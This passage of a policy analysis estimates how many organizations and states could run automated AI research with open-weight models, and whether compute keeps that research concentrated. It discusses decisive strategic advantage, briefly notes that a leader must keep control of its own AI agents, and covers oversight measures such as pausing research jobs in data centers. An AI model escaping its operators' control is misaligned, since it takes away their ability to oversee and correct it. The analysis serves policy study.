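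Splitting up the campus should do little harm to a fleet of agents. It should do more harm to large training runs, because their chips work best close together. The new plan would therefore do more to protect the UAE's ability to run an open-weight model than its ability to improve one.

### Shared machines, staff and purpose

Most public programs are meant to serve many users. The gigafactories are for researchers, public authorities and companies across Europe, especially start-ups and small firms. A machine shared among hundreds of groups can support many small fleets but not one large fleet, unless a government changes the allocation rules.

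Changing them would take chips away from people who already want more. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund offered computing time to start-ups and received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells computing power. That would keep 7,600 chips busy for a year, more chips than Isambard-AI has. The average request was equivalent to 38 chips for a year. That many Blackwell chips can run over 350 agents with long contexts, so a public program that granted these requests would create many groups able to do small-scale automated research.

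Staff may be harder to find than chips. Spring Fu, who directs a training academy at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told Khaleej Times that computing power sits idle without people who can use it. Automated research also needs people to set goals and judge results. A national laboratory that mainly runs physics simulations has skilled engineers but few people who have trained large language models.

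South Korea is better off in this respect because it probably has enough experienced people for a serious research program. Its government supports several competing groups of companies that build their own models. According to a science ministry count reported by Brookings and based on Epoch AI's list, South Korea had eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. It also makes the memory chips that agents depend on. Noetra's advantage is that its cluster serves a single project, so it wouldn't need to take chips from other users.

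None of these programs seems to state automated AI research as its purpose. The European call lists science, industry, competitiveness and sovereignty as its aims. It also mentions "AI-driven automation to optimise AI model training, inference, and services deployment", but this describes how a gigafactory should operate its computers. Noetra's mandate is robotics, and the Gulf projects mainly sell computing capacity.

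The US government has come closest to running automated AI research. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to build a platform on which AI agents test hypotheses and automate research. It targets scientific fields such as energy and materials, not the design of better AI, but the same agents and software could work on AI with fairly small changes. The department also has laboratories, its own computers, domestic chip suppliers and agreements with the leading AI companies. If a government set out to run automated AI research within a year, the United States could probably start first. It might not need open-weight models, since it can get access to better closed ones.

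### The case for pooling

Middle powers could combine their chips, money and staff. In September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada, as well as Gulf states, to pool computing power and investment to reduce the world's dependence on the United States and China. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such countries also have the talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. But many of the 87 presumably work for American companies, and the middle powers would have to persuade them to leave.

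Pooling compute helps most with experiments too large for one member. If seven gigafactories worked on one problem, they would have seven times the agents and experiment compute of a single site, and at λ = 0.5 they would progress 2.6 times as fast. If they worked separately, they could advance seven unrelated problems at once. A coalition therefore has little reason to pool for small tests, but a strong reason to do so if it wants to train very large models or keep up with a leader.

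In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that building a frontier model from scratch would cost $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $25 billion would buy about half of the middle powers' existing AI sector. The chips would run the project's own coding agents as well as experiments and training, so automated research is part of the plan in a way it isn't in any official program. Three million of these chips are equivalent to about 7.5 million H100s, close to what OpenAI was on course to have at the end of 2026. The coalition would have that much compute by about 2030.

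Leicht admits that his numbers could be far off and that some readers will take the plan as proof that the idea can't work. Brookings also thinks that a credible effort needs several hundred billion dollars, even if it focuses on industrial AI, and that the most plausible European and national sources can provide only tens of billions.

### The case against

Leicht expects the United States to offer individual coalition members data centers or exemptions from export controls if they leave, and he doubts that Britain could refuse. He also thinks South Korea and Japan are unlikely to be reliable partners because they need American security guarantees. That would leave the EU, Canada and Australia, without Korea's memory chips or Noetra's cluster. He proposes making members commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they can't withdraw.

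Europe's record with joint projects is mixed. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative. Airbus had a company, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American cloud providers. The gigafactory program shares some features with both. It has a budget and a customer, but it spreads its sites over at least seven countries, partly because each wants its own. The public money on offer has also halved, from the €20 billion the EU announced in February 2025 to €10 billion.

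Forethought suggests a cheaper alternative in which middle powers host data centers for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. This would work as long as the guarantee held, but after June 2026 few governments will be sure of that, since an American company can't promise access that its own government forbids. The buildings and chips would still be in the host's country, and it could threaten to seize them, but that would end its chances of buying more chips.

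Open weights would make pooling much cheaper. Most of Leicht's budget is for a coalition to develop its own frontier model. If someone published the weights of a model able to do automated research, the coalition could skip that stage and spend its money on chips for running and improving the model. Brookings similarly argues that today's Chinese open-weight models weaken the case for building another expensive general-purpose model.

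The members could also start with the machines they already have. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and a few commercial data centers could run parts of the same fleet while the larger experiments waited for a gigafactory. Each country would keep its own chips if it left, which makes leaving easier but joining less risky. This arrangement would not come close to matching an American company, but it would cost a small fraction of the $500 billion and could produce its first results before 2030.

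## How many organizations and states could take part

Between 1,300 and 11,000 organizations could run a thousand research agents on an efficient open-weight model, and 50 to 400 could run ten thousand agents along with a serious program of experiments. Only eight to eleven companies could work at the scale of the leading developers. Nobody seems to have published a count like this. The ranges come from databases that miss much of the world's computing power, and some steps in the calculation are guesses.

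### Three levels of automated research

A useful fleet has 1,000 agents and enough chips for small experiments. Running the agents on Kimi K2.6 with long contexts takes 90 Blackwell chips. Another 110 chips could run about 55 experiments a day, each training a one-billion-parameter model.

A serious program runs 10,000 agents on 900 chips and has another 4,100 chips for experiments, enough for about 20 medium-sized tests a day, each on a model with ten billion parameters.

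A frontier program has 100,000 agents and can run experiments near the size of the leading training runs. The agents need 9,000 chips. The number of chips needed for the experiments is harder to estimate, because developers rarely disclose how many a training run takes. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. The largest data center, Colossus 2, now has 1.475 million H100e, so at that ratio a leading run may take about 150,000 H100e, or 60,000 Blackwell chips. Three such runs at once, plus the agents and some smaller tests, would take about 200,000 chips.

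| Level | Agents | Blackwell chips | H100e | Rent per year | Owner's cost per year | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fleet | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | $12 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Serious program | 10,000 | 5,000 | 12,500 | $300 million | $80 million | $430 million |
| Frontier program | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | $12 billion | $3.3 billion | $17 billion |

The rent is based on the September 2026 price of $6.75 per chip-hour. The owner's cost comes from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, which estimates that a chip in a GB200 rack costs a hyperscaler that owns it $1.86 an hour. Building a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and buildings, land and power connections for the rest. The five largest data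 centers hold about 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt.

A small owner would pay more for each chip and get less output from it. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* reports that, in tests with 8,000 input tokens, each Blackwell chip in an ordinary server processed a quarter fewer tokens per second than one in a GB200 rack. A university with eight-chip servers might therefore need a third more chips to run the same number of agents.

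### How many chips there are, and how many the databases miss

In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 large AI data centers with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. If they all held as many H100e per gigawatt as the five largest, they would have about 17 million. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. This implies a world total of about 38 million H100e, with a range of 22 to 57 million. Sales data give a similar figure. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the stock has been tripling every year and installation takes three months, about 42 million are running now.

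Divided equally, 40 million H100e would be enough for 80,000 useful fleets, 3,200 serious programs or 80 frontier programs. The real numbers are much lower because the five American hyperscalers own most of the chips.

The databases are most complete for the largest sites. Epoch says it may be missing many data centers under 100 megawatts, although a site that size could hold about 110,000 H100e, enough for eight serious programs. The older dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which Epoch no longer maintains, includes smaller machines but covers only 10% to 20% of the computing power that existed in early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the dataset includes 43% of Meta's computing power, 10% of Amazon's cloud and none of Apple's. For machines built after 2024, it leaves out anything smaller than 1,000 H100s, which is twice the size of a useful fleet.

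Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia clusters by owner. In July it listed 100,128 GB200 and GB300 chips in operation. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, so the index covers only about 3% of that number. It is useful for identifying owners, but counting its entries would greatly underestimate how many there are.

### The eight companies at the frontier level

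Eight companies own or rent at least 500,000 H100e. The last three in the table each have at least that much in a single data center.

| Company | H100e | What the figure covers | Share needed for a frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | All chips owned, end of 2025 | 10% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | All chips owned, end of 2025 | 22% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Chips in use, end of 2025 | 29% |
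| SpaceXAI | 1.48 million | Colossus 2, November 2026 | 34% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Chips in use, end of 2025 | 42% |
| Oracle | 1.02 million | Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 49% |
| Amazon | 0.82 million | New Carlisle, November 2026 | 61% |
| Microsoft | 0.77 million | Fairwater Atlanta, November 2026 | 65% |

Some chips count toward two companies. Oracle owns Stargate Abilene but OpenAI uses it, and Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic. All eight companies probably have enough chips elsewhere to run programs at the same time, though this is least certain for Oracle, whose main AI business is renting out chips.

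Up to three more companies may qualify. CoreWeave is the most likely in the United States. IFP estimates that all Chinese companies together have 4.6 million H100e, including smuggled and rented chips, so one or two of them could have 500,000 each. ByteDance is the best candidate, but the largest Chinese site that Epoch links to it has only 123,000.

No government outside China is known to own enough compute for a frontier program, and it is unclear how much the Chinese government owns. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, has less than a tenth of what such a program needs. The United States and China could obtain enough by directing private companies to provide chips. The EU machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset had a combined 50,000 H100e in March 2025. Correcting for the dataset's incomplete coverage gives 250,000 to 500,000 H100e, so all of the EU's machines together would have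 supported one frontier program at most.

Two national plans could change this. Air Street Press lists up to 600,000 GB300 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and 260,000 Blackwell chips for South Korea, including chips for private companies. Either would be enough. But about 80% of the GB200 and GB300 chips in the index are only announced, and their owners haven't begun installing them. Humain's first installation has 6,000 chips, 1% of the announced maximum.

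### Who could run a serious program

Besides the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, at least seven companies seem to own 12,500 H100e or more: CoreWeave, Tesla, the cloud company Voltage Park, Deutsche Telekom, the French AI developer Mistral, Huawei and probably ByteDance. Mistral's cluster in France has 13,800 Blackwell chips, and Deutsche Telekom's in Munich has 10,000. SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea fall just short, with listed clusters of 4,000 Blackwell chips each.

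There are about 16 companies of this kind if these seven are 45% of them, and 70 if they are 10%. Adding the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI gives about 20 to 80 companies. This assumes the databases cover the same share of owners as of computing power, which probably makes the count too low, because smaller owners are easier to miss.

Among states, the United States qualifies with El Capitan and Germany with JUPITER, which it hosts for the EU. Saudi Arabia will qualify when Humain finishes its first installation. China almost certainly qualifies, and India and South Korea would if they could combine chips now in private clouds. The total is about three to eight states, a narrower range than for companies because governments publish more about their machines.

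Other organizations could rent chips. How many could do so depends on how much of the world's capacity they could get at short notice, which nobody has measured, though 1% to 10% seems reasonable. Most chips are already reserved, but data centers use only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, which Epoch attributes to idle time and maintenance. One percent of the world's 40 million H100e is enough for 32 serious programs, and 10% is enough for 320, if that many customers would each spend $300 million a year. Together, owners and renters come to roughly 50 to 400 organizations.

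Nobody could quickly rent enough computing power for a frontier program, because it would take more than 1% of the world's chips, many of them in one place.

### Who could run a useful fleet

The number of owners at this level is the least certain, since no database lists machines this small. Pilz and colleagues counted 389 confirmed machines that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. If those were 10% to 20% of the total, the world had about 2,000 to 4,000. Many of the early machines are too small, and large companies own several each, but the world's stock of chips has grown several-fold since then. Allowing for these factors, the estimate is 500 to 3,000 owners.

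That range is compatible with the supply of chips. If owners with between 500 and 12,500 H100e hold 5% to 10% of the world's stock and average 2,000 each, there are 1,000 to 2,000 such owners.

Most of the organizations would be companies, including small cloud providers. Perhaps 20 to 100 would be universities, a guess based mainly on the $17 million cost of building such a machine. Between 25 and 50 states probably own or fund enough chips, counting the hosts of the EU's 19 AI factories and the national programs elsewhere. Almost any other government could afford to rent them.

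The same 1% to 10% of the world's chips would let 800 to 8,000 organizations rent a useful fleet, bringing the total to between 1,300 and 11,000. A university that needs a fleet for only a month would pay about $1 million, so more organizations could take part by taking turns.

### How the count changes with the assumptions

A serious program takes 25 times as many chips as a useful fleet, and the number of possible owners is 20 to 35 times smaller. As a rule of thumb, doubling the number of chips required halves the number of participants at these two levels. The table applies this rule to several changes:

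| Assumption | Useful fleet | Serious program | Frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,300–11,000 | 50–400 | 8–11 |
| Short contexts (27,000 tokens) | 1,900–16,000 | 60–470 | 8–11 |
| Long contexts, reread at every step | 750–6,300 | 40–310 | 8–11 |
| 10 times the tokens per task | 260–2,200 | 20–150 | 8–10 |
| 30 times the hardware per agent | 90–800 | 10–65 | 8–9 |
| Owners divert only 10% of their chips | 850–8,300 | 40–350 | 2–6 |
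| One more year of better algorithms | 1,900–16,000 | 60–450 | 8–11 |

Context length makes little difference to the total except for a useful fleet, where agents take up almost half of the chips. In a frontier program, agents take up less than 5%, so even rereading every text adds only about 8% to the total.

The number of tokens per task matters much more, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a tenfold range for it even on software tasks. If an actor must run ten times as many agents to do the same work, a useful fleet grows from 200 chips to about 1,000. A model that needs 30 times the hardware per agent, which is within the range for today's leading closed models, would raise that to 2,800 chips. Renting 2,800 chips at the September price would cost about $170 million a year, and no more than 800 organizations could take part. This case deserves the most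 weight in the first months after a release.

The share of chips that owners divert to research has the most effect on the number of organizations that could run a frontier program. A company that diverts 10% of its chips needs 5 million H100e in total to run one. Google had about that many a year ago, and OpenAI was on course for 7 million by the end of 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic may also have reached 5 million, but the evidence is weaker. A low share reduces the counts at the other two levels less, because customers who rent chips for research can use all of them.

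Another year of better algorithms would cut the number of chips needed for agents by a factor of 3.2 but would not make experiments smaller. This would increase the number of possible useful fleets by about 45% and the number of serious programs by less than 15%. If the world's stock of chips also tripled and the share available to renters stayed the same, three times as many could rent, although other customers might take the new chips first.

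The frontier level will also rise. The record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If leading training runs grow as fast, a frontier program will need about 1.6 million H100e a year from now. Most of the eight companies should grow quickly enough to keep up, but a company that has just reached 500,000 H100e would fall behind.

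### Who would actually do it

An organization with enough chips may have better uses for them, such as renting them out. An owner that runs its own agents gives up $6.75 an hour in rent on a chip that costs a hyperscaler $1.86 an hour, so the real cost of using the chip is over three times its accounting cost. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that SpaceXAI had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than the yearly rent for a frontier program.

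At the frontier level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have the staff and the motive to take part. Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI might join them, while Oracle would probably keep renting out its chips. There are therefore four to seven likely participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have better closed models, so an open-weight release would change little for them. Microsoft and Amazon could gain more because they have plenty of chips but, according to Epoch AI, their AI labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

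At the level of serious programs, more candidates drop out because they use their chips for other purposes. Of the seven companies named above and the three state-backed machines, Mistral, ByteDance and Huawei seem the most likely to use their chips for AI research. Tesla works on cars and robots, CoreWeave and Voltage Park rent out their chips, and El Capitan runs weapons simulations. If that share, three in ten, is typical, 15 to 120 organizations would run a serious program. The share could be higher among renters, since an organization that pays $300 million a year for chips presumably has a plan for them.

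The US license threshold of about 750 H100s lets Chinese companies rent enough chips abroad for a useful fleet, but not enough for a serious program.

People are probably the scarcest resource for running a useful fleet of agents. At OpenAI's ratio of about one agent running around the clock for each researcher, a thousand agents would need about a thousand researchers. The earlier estimate of 16 people covers only the time they spend intervening when agents get stuck, so the number needed for good research is probably in between. Mink points out in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that early access to powerful models also gives the leading companies time to work out how to use agents. A university that downloads the weights would have to learn this for itself.

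If one in ten organizations able to run a useful fleet has enough experienced people and wants to do AI research, 130 to 1,100 would take part. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and it could rise quickly if agents needed less supervision. More reliable agents could therefore add as many participants as cheaper chips would.

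## Whether compute keeps a near-tie concentrated

If two actors hold the same model and one has a hundred times the other's chips, its research goes ten times as fast at λ = 0.5, and 40 times as fast at λ = 0.8. In a year, the smaller actor makes the progress that the larger one makes in five weeks or nine days. The next table applies the same power law to gaps in compute from earlier sections:

| Compared | Gap in compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
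|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 2.8× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| Top American and Chinese developers | 16× | 2.3× | 4× | 9× |
| Frontier program and serious program | 40× | 3× | 6× | 19× |
| Leader and follower in the example | 100× | 4× | 10× | 40× |
| Frontier program and useful fleet | 1,000× | 8× | 32× | 251× |

A near-tie in models would therefore remain fairly close among the largest developers, but much less close for someone with downloaded weights and only a few hundred chips.

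These ratios assume that both sides can scale their experiments to the chips they have. Suppose a training run takes 150,000 H100e for three months. A leader with a million H100e could do six of these runs at once, while a follower with 10,000 would need almost four years for one. If progress depends on experiments of that size, the follower's agents can't contribute much, however well they reason.

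The follower may also have an older model. If efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, a model six months behind needs about 1.8 times as many chips for the same work. If this applied to all the research, the leader would be 13 times as fast instead of ten at λ = 0.5, and 63 times as fast instead of 40 at λ = 0.8. This matters much less than the gap in chips, unless the older model can't do some essential task at all.

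### What copying does to the gap

So far the follower has had to discover everything itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of rivalry between two AI powers, adds what it learns from the leader:

follower's pace = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the pace of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Copying slows as the gap closes. If the leader advances at a steady pace *ν*, the gap settles at (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*.

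Gan's main example has a *δ* of 10.6% a month. The table below rounds this to 10% and starts the follower six months behind. It gives the lag two years later, in months of the leader's progress:

| Follower's compute | Copies 10% of the gap a month | Copies 5% | Copies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 0.5 | 1.8 | 6 |
| A hundredth, λ = 0.3 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| A hundredth, λ = 0.5 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 27.6 |
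| A hundredth, λ = 0.8 | 9.4 | 15.4 | 29.4 |

For the follower with few chips, the rate of copying matters far more than λ. If it copies 10% of the gap each month, it stays within about nine months of the leader indefinitely, whereas without copying it falls more than nine months further behind every year. Copying alone never lets it catch up with a leader that keeps advancing, so it would also need more chips to do that.

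The value of *δ* is the weak point. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. For a 16-fold gap in compute and λ = 0.5, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 months, close to the Chinese developers' actual lag of seven months. The match isn't an independent test, because the calibration used a similar lag.

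### When research makes agents cheaper

Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, which can then find still better algorithms. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the amount of AI labor as compute times efficiency, *C* × *A*. Putting this into the usual equation for research gives

dA/dt = constant × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If β is greater, each takes longer. The equation leaves out experiment compute, so it gives the feedback loop its best chance.

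Suppose the leader has a hundred times the follower's chips, λ is 0.5, both start with the same algorithms and neither copies the other. The leader's efficiency doubles every six months at first:

| β | Leader's efficiency after three years | Follower's | Ratio after one year | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 680× | 1.5× | 4 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 64× | 1.5× | 3.5 | 42 |
| 1 | 9.5× | 1.5× | 2.5 | 6.5 |

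In every row, the follower takes ten times as long as the leader to reach a given level of efficiency. When β is low, the leader widens its lead during that time. In the first row, the leader can run 100 times as many agents as the follower at the start and 44,000 times as many after three years.

Diminishing returns slow the widening of the gap but don't stop it. At β = 1, the leader's efficiency grows by 187% in the first year and the follower's by 14%. In the fourth year, the figures are 50% and 12%. For the gap to close, there must be a limit to how efficient the algorithms can get, and the follower must copy the leader. If the limit were a tenfold gain, the leader would reach it in about three years and the follower, on its own research, in 31. A follower that closed 10% of the gap each month by copying would nearly catch up within a few years, because a leader at the limit has effectively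 stopped improving.

The feedback can also widen the gap between two leaders with equal chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if λ exceeds β by 0.39, the average of the central estimates for three areas of AI research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. If one developer starts six months before the other, its algorithms are 2.6 times as efficient as the second developer's when the second starts, and 50 times as efficient eleven months later. The lead is still six months, but by then developers make far more progress in six months. This is why Ord thinks that AI systems improving their successors would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make it more likely that the winner takes all.

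Whether λ exceeds β is uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1. The true ratio may also be lower than the estimates, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

The time each round of improvement takes also limits the leader. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one. Progress can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) quantifies this limit. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement, after allowing for rising difficulty, and a cycle takes six months, a small lead in efficiency (counted in doublings) can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More chips raise that limit only if they shorten the cycle. Since a frontier training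 run can take three months, the limit probably starts to constrain the leader well before it reaches the 50-fold lead in the example.

### The case that concentration holds

Everything above depends on what the leader lets others see. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that meaningfully speed up AI research, half said no, a fifth said yes, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

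Those who expected secrecy mostly gave commercial reasons. Twelve interviewees said that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten said that chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research, and one guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six expected companies to worry about others copying the model or misusing it. One described a middle course in which a company never releases its largest model and sells smaller ones distilled from it.

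The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations. But their reasoning holds up well a year later, because Anthropic has already limited how customers can use Fable 5 for AI research.

Revenue also supports concentration. Dean forecast in April 2025 that revenue would let the two or three largest developers each use 15–20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, crowding out smaller users in the United States and elsewhere. The forecast has done well so far. Dean expected the leader to have about 9% of the world's compute around the end of 2025, which matches OpenAI's share of all the chips sold by then. Dean also expected the leading company's annualized revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's had already reached $81 billion by the end of October.

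However, a developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up some of the sales that pay for its chips. Ten of the interviewees thought financial pressure would push companies to release their models, and a start-up founder among them noted that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year. A developer could sell a weaker version instead, but followers can learn from that version too. A leader could avoid this trade-off only if its internal research succeeded before the money ran out.

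### The case that it erodes

Three of the interviewees doubted that secrecy could work at all. Employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and different groups make the same discovery independently. This has been true of AI research so far, and it accounts for much of what *δ* measures. Automation may weaken these effects. Trammell points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave a company to start a competitor.

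Burtsev makes the best theoretical argument for the followers, by modeling developers as a network. An improvement at one developer helps the others, whose improvements then help it in turn. The network can therefore sustain accelerating progress even if each developer is too small to do so alone. In one simulation, three developers that shared freely went from human-level AI to far beyond it in 2.8 years, while three that didn't share took 6.1 years, even though the sharing group put in 20% less effort. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the years mean little. The result also assumes that developers benefit a lot from each other's improvements, which is more plausible when they all run the same open-weight model.

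Whether a real network could match a leader again depends on chips. Forty serious programs have as much compute as one frontier program of minimum size. By the earlier estimate, 15 to 120 organizations would run a serious program. 120 would together have 1.5 million H100e, a little less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Matching Google's chips at that date would take 400 programs. Hosts and cloud companies make it easy to join the network, but their chips are already in the total.

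The network would have to publish quickly and avoid duplicating work to use its chips as well as a single company does. The leader could also combine anything the network published with its own secret findings. Sharing can therefore keep a group of followers from falling further behind and move them well ahead of isolated developers of the same size, but it seems unlikely to put them ahead of the leader.

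Followers do best on work that a larger fleet of agents can't speed up much. If today's tools can coordinate only 10,000 agents on one project, a million agents will finish it no sooner than 10,000 would. For prompts, serving software and much fine-tuning, tests take so little compute that a small actor can try every good idea it has. The leader can still cover more topics at once, but it can't be much faster on each.

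Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but also that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. They don't settle on either case, which seems right on present evidence, because the answer depends mostly on how fast followers copy leaders once agents do the research, and nobody has observed that yet. Concentration is still more likely for the first year or two, because the leaders already have the chips and followers need time to copy what the leaders find.

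### What a decisive advantage would take

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others, even if they work together. Faster research isn't enough, because the leader also has to turn its results into something that works in the world, and much of that doesn't speed up with more agents. Chan and colleagues list scientific experiments, supply chains for unusual materials, and regulation as examples. Suppose a follower needs ten months to design a new weapon and the leader needs one, but both need a year to build it. The leader finishes in 13 months and the follower in 22, so a tenfold advantage in research speed produces a nine-month lead.

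A nine-month lead could be decisive if the leader has a weapon that works immediately and the other side has no defense against it. Cyber operations come closest to meeting these conditions because they require little construction. But defenders' agents can also work at full speed, although their organizations may be slow to install the fixes.

A rival government that expects to lose everything also has a reason to threaten or attack first, and data centers are large, fixed targets. The leader would have to protect them, keep its suppliers of memory and lithography machines cooperating, and either hide its lead or deter an attack until it could use that lead. It would also have to keep control of its own AI agents, because otherwise it would not really hold the decisive advantage they gave it.

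In Gan's scenario, a leader and a follower agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues and passes the leader's frozen position after 12. The leader restarts when the pause ends and still arrives first at AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the follower's research is only 13% as fast at the same capability level. The follower's lead therefore matters only if it can do something with it during the remaining two years of the pause.

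Many outcomes don't depend on who does the research first. If a hospital network finds a better treatment, or a university works out why a training method makes models deceptive, it can use the result whatever the leaders are doing. Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have AI systems that can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. A few hundred agents could do much of this work, since checking a company's claims takes less compute than matching its research.

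Small fleets can also do harm without being first, as in Ord's case of someone who needs only a few answers about chemical or biological weapons. A follower could also cause an accident. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader devotes a fixed share of its compute to research, chosen to balance the risk of a catastrophe against delay without losing the lead. The chance of a catastrophe is then 57%, of which the follower accounts for 33 percentage points and the leader for 24. The numbers are assumptions, but it is plausible that a follower that learns less about safety can be the larger danger even though it is behind. The follower's fleet would be much larger than a university's, though, and the risk from a thousand agents on an old model is presumably far smaller.

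### What control over chips allows

A government that controls the supply of chips can restrict exports, make cloud companies check their customers, or decide who gets capacity first.

Export rules slow a rival's own research but do little about copying. Gan compares several measures against a follower that needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped:

| Measure | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
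| None | 12.0 |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 |
| Slow the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 |
| Halve the rate of copying | 14.9 |

Slowing the follower's research by 25% would require removing about 44% of its compute, because Gan assumes that research pace grows with the square root of compute. Protecting secrets therefore looks like the better tool against this follower, although the comparison uses arbitrary sizes for the measures and ignores their costs. Restricting chips matters much more against a rival that relies on its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything.

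Customer checks apply to people who rent computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centers that run automated AI research, including ways to pause specific research jobs in an emergency. Such checks could easily find a serious program, since it needs 5,000 chips. They would miss anyone who owns their hardware, and most useful fleets, which are the size of an ordinary commercial order. A government could also reserve computing time for safety research, or for universities and start-ups that a shortage would otherwise price out.

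The main objection is that these powers would protect the companies that are already ahead. A rule for cloud customers restricts a start-up that rents its chips but not Google, which owns its chips. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research everywhere except at "a favored company". Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought that enforcing limits on automated research would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Almost all the interviewees favored requiring companies to disclose what they are doing.

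A threshold based on the size of the research program, counting both owned and rented chips, would answer part of the objection. At 200,000 chips, the rule would cover eight to eleven companies and exempt small fleets. The government would still have a say in which of those companies may proceed.

One argument for keeping the leading group small is that rivals can agree to slow down more easily when there are few of them to watch. But equality within that group makes an agreement harder, because each side has less time to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's example, deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the weaker follower. Spreading chips more evenly would weaken any single developer's control over AI research, but it would also make it harder for developers to pause if the research became dangerous.
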